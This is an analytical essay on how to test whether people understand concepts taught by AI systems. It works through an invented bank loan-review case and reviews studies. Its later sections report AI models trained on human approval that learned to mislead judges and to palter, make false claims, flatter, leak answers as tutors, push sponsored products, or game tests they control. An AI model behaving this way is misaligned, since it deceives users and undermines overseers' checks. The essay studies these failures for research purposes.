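| Right labels accepted, out of 1,900 | 1,805 | 1,710 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 1,810 (90.5%) | 1,790 (89.5%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0 | 2.1 |

The reviewer who defers has slightly higher accuracy, although she lets through almost five times as many mistakes. Someone who accepted every label without reading the files would score higher still, at 95%. Agreeing with the system raises accuracy here because its labels are so rarely wrong.

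Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from her general readiness to say yes. They measure the ability with *d′*, pronounced "d-prime":

*d′* = *z*(share of right labels accepted) − *z*(share of wrong labels accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28, and 20% becomes about −0.84. The reviewer who has grasped the concept has a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. The reviewer who defers accepts both kinds of label at the same rate, so her *d′* is zero. A suspicious reviewer who rejects 95% of both kinds also has a *d′* of zero.

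One way to picture *d′* is to imagine that each label gives the reviewer an impression of how well it fits the firm. Right labels usually seem to fit better than wrong ones, but the impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves, one for right labels and one for wrong. *d′* is the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations. The reviewer accepts every label that seems to fit better than some threshold, and she can move the threshold without changing how well she tells right labels from wrong ones.

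The reviewer with grasp scored only 89.5% because her threshold was strict. If she relaxed it until she accepted 95% of the right labels, she would accept about 32% of the wrong ones. Her *d′* would still be about 2.1, but her accuracy would rise to 93.7%, above that of the reviewer who defers. The best threshold depends on whether the bank loses more by accepting a wrong label or by rejecting a right one.

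The bank has to plant errors because a good system makes too few of its own, only about five in a hundred labels. Even 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the reviewer accepts 4 of them, the true rate at which she accepts errors could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Making half of all the labels wrong would give a better estimate from the same number of files, and ordinary accuracy would then clearly separate the two reviewers (50% against 85%). But she would soon notice that something was wrong with the system and check more carefully than usual.

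Planted errors also have to be plausible. Almost anyone could reject the label on a firm that opened last week, so rejecting it would not show whether she understood the concept. If only the system has the concept, the bank can create an error only by reversing one of the system's labels. A high *d′* then shows that she sorts firms as the system does, even if the system sorts them badly.

### What other tests add

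A learner can pass an unaided test on new cases by relying on a cue that happens to fit the concept, such as a firm's old-fashioned name. The bank can check for this by changing one fact about a firm and asking the reviewer whether its label should change. A reviewer who relies on the name will change her answer when the firm rebrands. The bank should also ask reviewers how the change would affect the firm's chances of repaying, since having the concept involves more than sorting firms.

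Balepur and colleagues asked their students similar questions, about what would happen to the game if a piece of its code changed. The agent's users showed a lasting disadvantage on the study's other three types of question, but not on this one. Each student answered at most three of these questions, which may be too few to show a difference. The questions also displayed the piece of code, so a good programmer might have worked out the answer without understanding the rest of her own program. Questions about changed cases test whether someone understands a concept only if general knowledge isn't enough to answer them.

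Asking a learner to explain the concept can show whether she knows why a case belongs. The 2020 study of the island game graded players' written explanations from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned 1. An answer earned 4 if it also explained how making two pairs left the opponent unable to block both. In one of Muggleton and colleagues' experiments, 78 students saw unnamed logical rules for family relations, answered seven questions about each rule and tried to name it. Students who correctly named the rule for "ancestor" averaged 5.75 right answers, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But students who misnamed "grandparent" still averaged 5.04, so people can often use a rule they describe wrongly.

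A stricter test would have somebody else sort new firms using the learner's explanation. If the second person does well, the explanation contained the concept. But the learner might have recited the system's definition without understanding it, so the second person should also be able to ask the learner about cases the definition doesn't settle. This test is unfair to someone like the strong chess player who recognises checkmate but struggles to say how.

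None of these tests shows whether a learner improved because of the concept or merely because a lesson made her pay attention. To find out, the bank needs to teach some reviewers a *sham concept*. It could pick 20 firms at random, say they have "latent momentum", and give explanations as polished as those for the real concept. If these reviewers later sort firms under recoverable strain as well as the reviewers who learned the real concept, the content of the lesson made no difference. If they feel they understand "latent momentum" as well as the other reviewers feel they understand the real concept, that feeling is not evidence of understanding, because there is nothing to understand about "latent momentum".

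To detect an illusion of understanding, the bank could ask, "How many of these 20 firms will you sort correctly without the system?" The answer is easier to compare with a test score than the ratings Eleftheriou and colleagues collected. A learner who predicts 18 and gets 11 has overestimated herself by 7, while one who predicts 11 and gets 11 hasn't learned much but has no illusion about it. The learner has to predict her score before the test, because taking it will show her what she can't do.

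Finally, a learner who does well on a test the same day may only be remembering the lesson. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and say it is unknown whether the effects they found last for hours or days. They cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework performed worse later. If a learner fails a delayed test, only an earlier test can show whether she forgot the concept or never grasped it. The delayed test needs new questions, because taking the first test is itself practice. The bank would also have to know how often she had used the system in the meantime.

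### A combined protocol

The tests catch different failures, so a full trial would use all of them. Because planted errors could teach people a false version of the concept, the test that uses them should come last on the first day, and the researchers should correct the errors before participants leave.

| Step | What these studies have done |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect likely misunderstandings and write questions that expose them. Check that people who never learned the concept fail. | In part. Balepur and colleagues checked that two students could not guess the answers about code they had not seen. |
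| 2. Randomly assign people to the system's explanation, the examples alone or a sham concept. | The first two groups, in both studies led by Ai. None gave people a sham concept. |
| 3. Ask people to predict their scores. | In part. Eleftheriou and colleagues collected ratings of understanding instead. |
| 4. Remove the AI, record the screen, and test new and changed cases. Count skipped questions separately. | Yes, though in different studies. Shen and Tamkin recorded screens, and Liu and colleagues counted skipped questions. |
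| 5. Have each learner explain the concept to someone else, and test that person. | In part. Ai and colleagues graded written explanations in 2020 but did not use them to teach anyone. |
| 6. Bring back the AI with some planted errors, and calculate *d′*. | Not for a concept people had just learned. Marcoccia and colleagues showed people wrong answers to questions about films. |
| 7. Test everyone again a month later with new questions. | Not for a concept that an AI introduced. Barcaui's trial concerned coursework. |

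None of these studies combined all seven steps, so they can't show how many learners would pass one test and fail another. A trial needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, or about 192 people for the three groups in step 2. It should also teach several concepts, because a single one might be unusually easy or already familiar.

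A bank with only one reviewer can't run such a trial, but it can use parts of it. It could have her label applications for an afternoon without seeing the system's labels, after first predicting her score. It could then plant 20 errors in the system's labels for a few hundred old applications, so that a mistake wouldn't affect anyone's loan. This would show whether she can work without the system and notice when it is wrong, but not whether its explanation taught her more than the examples would have.

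## Testing whether a concept has steered a judgment

The tests in the combined protocol score how a loan reviewer uses the concept, not the loans it leads her to approve, so she could pass every test and still approve 20 firms that lose the bank money. Planted errors wouldn't expose the problem, because the label "sound or recoverable" is correct for all 80 firms that have it.

To test for steering, the bank has to keep the files the same and change the concept. Let *J*(*x*, *a*) be the reviewer's decision about file *x* after she has learned concept *a*. The amount of steering between concepts *a* and *b* is then

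share of files for which *J*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *J*(*x*, *b*)

The bank should count how many decisions changed rather than compare the number of approvals. Suppose one concept led her to approve the 60 steady firms and the 20 strained ones, and another led her to approve the steady firms and the 20 others with falling income. She would approve 80 firms either way, but 40 of her decisions would differ.

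### Judging the same files under rival concepts

The bank should randomly assign each reviewer one concept, because a reviewer who learns a second will still remember the first and can't easily judge the files without it. In the invented records, reviewers who learned the three-way division would approve 60 firms, and those who learned "sound or recoverable" would approve 80. The 20 firms they disagree on are all under recoverable strain. Once the bank separates these firms from the rest of the combined class, it can see their 15% default rate.

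Real reviewers would also disagree for reasons unrelated to the concepts they learned. If two people who learned the same concept differ on 8 files in 100, the bank should expect about 8 differences per 100 files between people who learned different concepts, even if the concepts have no effect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to sixty years of research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot based on how a question was asked. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from data used to train AI, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

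An experiment in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) resembles this check. People made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true, and the claims were worded in six ways, including an emotional version and one that appealed to prestige. How often people accepted false claims varied with the wording (p = 0.038), but how often they accepted true claims did not reliably vary (p = 0.23). The researchers conclude that framing mainly affects false claims, though one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two effects differ. Wording mattered only when people said they knew the topic well, so a reviewer's experience may not protect her from its influence.

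However, new wording doesn't change how cases are grouped. The study of policy experts with and without GPT-4's list of topics came closer to testing a new grouping, but nobody in it received a rival list. An experiment that teaches people rival concepts from an AI and compares their decisions appears to have been designed but not yet run. It would also reveal only differences between the concepts someone thought to try. If two concepts both mixed strained firms with steady ones, they would produce the same approvals, and the comparison would miss the flaw they share.

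### Restating the case in older words

The bank could also describe each firm in words the reviewer knew before the system arrived, and ask her to decide again. It could either put the firm back in its old class, "falling income", or spell out the new concept's definition. These two descriptions can lead to different decisions. The table compares them for the bank's records and for records in which only 1 of the 20 strained firms had defaulted. The reviewer approves any class with a default rate below 10%.

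| Description of the 20 strained firms | 3 of the 20 defaulted | 1 of the 20 defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound or recoverable" (80 firms) | 7.5%, approve | 5%, approve |
| "Falling income" (40 firms) | 25%, refuse | 20%, refuse |
| "Falling income and a long trading history" (20 firms) | 15%, refuse | 5%, approve |

If she returns to the old class, she refuses the 20 firms in both cases, so this test would reject a good concept along with a bad one. Spelling out the definition distinguishes the two cases, because she then still approves only when the strained firms are good borrowers.

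*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tried something similar on seven language models, presenting identical probabilities as gains or as losses, much as a bank might report that 17 of 20 firms repaid or that 3 of 20 defaulted. The models' advice changed between yes, no and uncertain in 32.41% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". In a matched comparison, restating the probabilities in one standard form cut such changes from 34.20% to 6.68%. The bank reviewer's problem is harder because the 7.5% and the 15% are different facts, rather than two phrasings of the same information, and she has to find the one she hasn't seen.

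A sound concept may fail this check if people lack the words for it. A grandmaster who learned from AlphaZero to provoke a pawn with his bishop might abandon the move if he has to justify it in ordinary chess terms, because even the researchers weren't sure how to describe the idea. He should look at his results before giving up the concept.

### Asking other suppliers, and asking what they gain

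The reviewer could also get concepts from suppliers with different interests. A lending department gains when she approves a loan, while a credit insurer loses when a firm defaults. If each trained a system on its own records and both systems grouped strained firms with steady ones, a wish to lend more would be a less likely explanation for the grouping. If only the lending department's system did so, she would know to ask for separate figures for strained and steady firms. Both systems could still make the same mistake if their records were similar. This check, too, appears to have been proposed but not yet tried for concepts.

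People may not know which of two sources influenced them more. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants could use AI summaries and information from other users. The AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. The bank should therefore record the reviewer's decision after each supplier's lesson, rather than ask her at the end which one convinced her.

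Finally, the bank can tell the reviewer what the supplier stood to gain and let her reconsider. Researchers have tested versions of this, with discouraging results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search engine, which ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

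Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants made this choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had kept their books still did. But this average includes people who had never chosen a sponsored book and had little reason to change their minds. Participants also couldn't swap their book for another, so someone might prefer the book to a dollar and still think she would have chosen a different one without the chatbot.

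Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat them as being in the right. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. They are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The banner also described the chatbot's habits rather than anyone's motives, and participants saw it during the conversation instead of reconsidering afterwards.

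These experiments suggest that a reviewer who learns about a motive may distrust the system and still approve the same loans. If she knows that the bank rewards its system for every loan, she has a reason to look for a hidden figure but doesn't know which one. She would do better to see the 15% at the same time. Disclosing motives also wouldn't help if a system had combined the firms out of statistical caution, because there would be no ulterior motive to disclose.

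### Which judgment is better

A better concept ought to change some judgments, so a difference between two groups of reviewers doesn't show that either group is wrong. Someone has to say what makes one decision better than another. In lending, the standard can be repayments and profits, but the bank learns whether a firm would repay only if it lends to the firm. If reviewers refuse all the strained firms, the bank could lend to some of them anyway to find out, but it would lose money if they defaulted at the recorded rate.

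In ethics or long-range policy, there may be no later result to check a judgment against. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong discusses how people extend concepts to situations their inventors didn't foresee. One of his favourite examples of a successful extension is the progress from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. An eighteenth-century opponent of women's suffrage would have called it a mistake, and no later measurement could have settled the dispute. Armstrong says that whether a concept has been extended "well" is a judgment based on our values.

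ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge tries to avoid teaching an AI human values. The AI answers factual questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles, who writes and makes videos about AI safety, made the stronger claim that this division of work fails in situations strange enough to make people revise their concepts, because how they revise them depends on what they value. An AI could use factual questions to learn every concept people now have and still be unable to predict how people would extend those concepts.

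Two lenders, for example, could agree on every fact about the bakery but disagree about whether it has a long trading history, if one values experienced managers and the other values loyal customers. A system that answers the question for them has to adopt one of their purposes or one of its own.

Miles argued for his claim but didn't prove it, and said that his colleague Alex Flint was working on a post that would move towards proving some related claims. The argument probably doesn't apply to every concept. Armstrong points out that some old concepts have only one real successor and others have several. He says physicists had no real choice about how to carry mass over into relativity, but "temperature" now has two successors, the physical quantity and how hot something feels. Miles's claim seems right when there are several successors, because someone has to choose between them. If there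 is only one, people need to share little more than a wish for accurate predictions to agree on it.

So the reviewer's old vocabulary isn't neutral either, since "falling income" reflects what earlier lenders cared about. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence also makes it doubtful that she had a settled judgment before the system influenced her. She can still ask whether a concept serves a purpose she states beforehand, such as profit. Where people can't agree on a purpose, Armstrong suggests being conservative across the possible extensions by choosing something acceptable under all of them. The 60 steady firms, for example, are acceptable whether or not she groups them with the strained firms. He calls this a placeholder rather than a full method, and it doesn't work when what is good under one extension is exactly what is bad under another.

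### When a test becomes a training target

A bank that finds a good test might want to train its system to do well on it, but this can ruin the test. If the bank rewards the system whenever a reviewer says she understands, the system will learn whatever makes reviewers say so, and writing soothing explanations may be easier than teaching.

People's reports of their own understanding are only loosely related to what they can do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants read explanations of an AI's decisions and then tried to predict its decisions. When all the explanations were correct, 59% said they understood how the AI worked. When only 55% of the explanations were correct, 37% still said so, although their predictions were much worse. Averaged over the whole experiment, the correlation between ratings of understanding and accurate predictions was at most 0.24. *Rating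 the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's confidence in their own abilities rose and fell with their impression of a chatbot, while their performance did not.

Most chatbots have had some training on human approval, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. In an early and much-cited experiment on the possible effects of this training, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for a program.

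After training, people's approval of the models' answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, and their approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, but the models had barely become more correct. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple checks but were harder to read.

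Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The model that supplied the rewards never received the passages. When they corrected both faults in one version of the experiment and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

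Their results don't show that the two faults caused the whole effect, although they claim this in one place. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, it learned little and didn't trade accuracy for reward. Wen and colleagues, replying in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, defended the missing passages as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text. This defense doesn't show that standard training misleads people, but it does make the experiment relevant to an overseer who lacks a concept, because she can't check the system's claims either. A reasonable reading is that training for approval teaches persuasion when neither the model nor the judge has a way to find the truth.

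Later work supports the general worry more than it supports Wen and colleagues' figures. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to satisfy users of a simulated shop. When the model didn't know whether a product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model seemed to know the truth about as well as before, but its claims depended less on that knowledge. Training also increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a model might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. The default rate for "sound or recoverable" firms could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

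Liang and colleagues used small models that are now old, but approval is still a poor target for newer ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark in which a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. It was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter. In separate studies, about 400 people discussed policies or worked on emails with these versions, and rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy, but training on their ratings would still have moved the model away from the accuracy-first version.

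Tests of what a learner can do are harder to cheat than her reports, because the system has to change her performance and not just her opinion of it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards an AI tutor for how much a student improves. When the student does better after the lesson, the gain is

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. The tutor also has to avoid false statements, such as confirming a student's mistake.

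A tutor can still raise scores by giving away answers. In early experiments for *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor was rewarded when medical students reached the right diagnosis, and it learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon. Rewarding friendliness could also make the tutor too agreeable. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a simulated student solved the problem again after the lesson with access to the tutoring conversation, so detecting leaked answers required a separate judge. Unaided and delayed tests are less vulnerable to this, provided the tutor has never seen the questions and so can't give away the answers.

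Other tests of understanding are hard to game through training if the system doesn't control them. If it chose the planted errors, it could make them obvious and give every reviewer a high *d′*. If it graded a reviewer's explanations, it could reward her for repeating its phrases. If it chose which concept to teach, it could pick an easy one so that reviewers improved quickly.

None of this prevents steering. Reviewers could learn to sort "sound or recoverable" firms perfectly, so rewarding a system for their unaided scores would give it no incentive to teach a different class. Rewarding it for passing the checks for steering is no safer. If the reward depends on judgments staying the same after restatement, the system could write the restatements itself and omit the 15%, or teach only concepts that don't change any judgments.

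Rewarding good outcomes deals with steering more directly. In *RLHS* (2025), people or models rated an AI's advice after seeing a simulation of what would follow from it. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. Such ratings could count against a class that led to bad loans, and the bank wouldn't have to wait years for the firms to default. But the bank would depend on the simulation, and a simulation built from its records of the cheap-credit years would probably show too many strained firms repaying.
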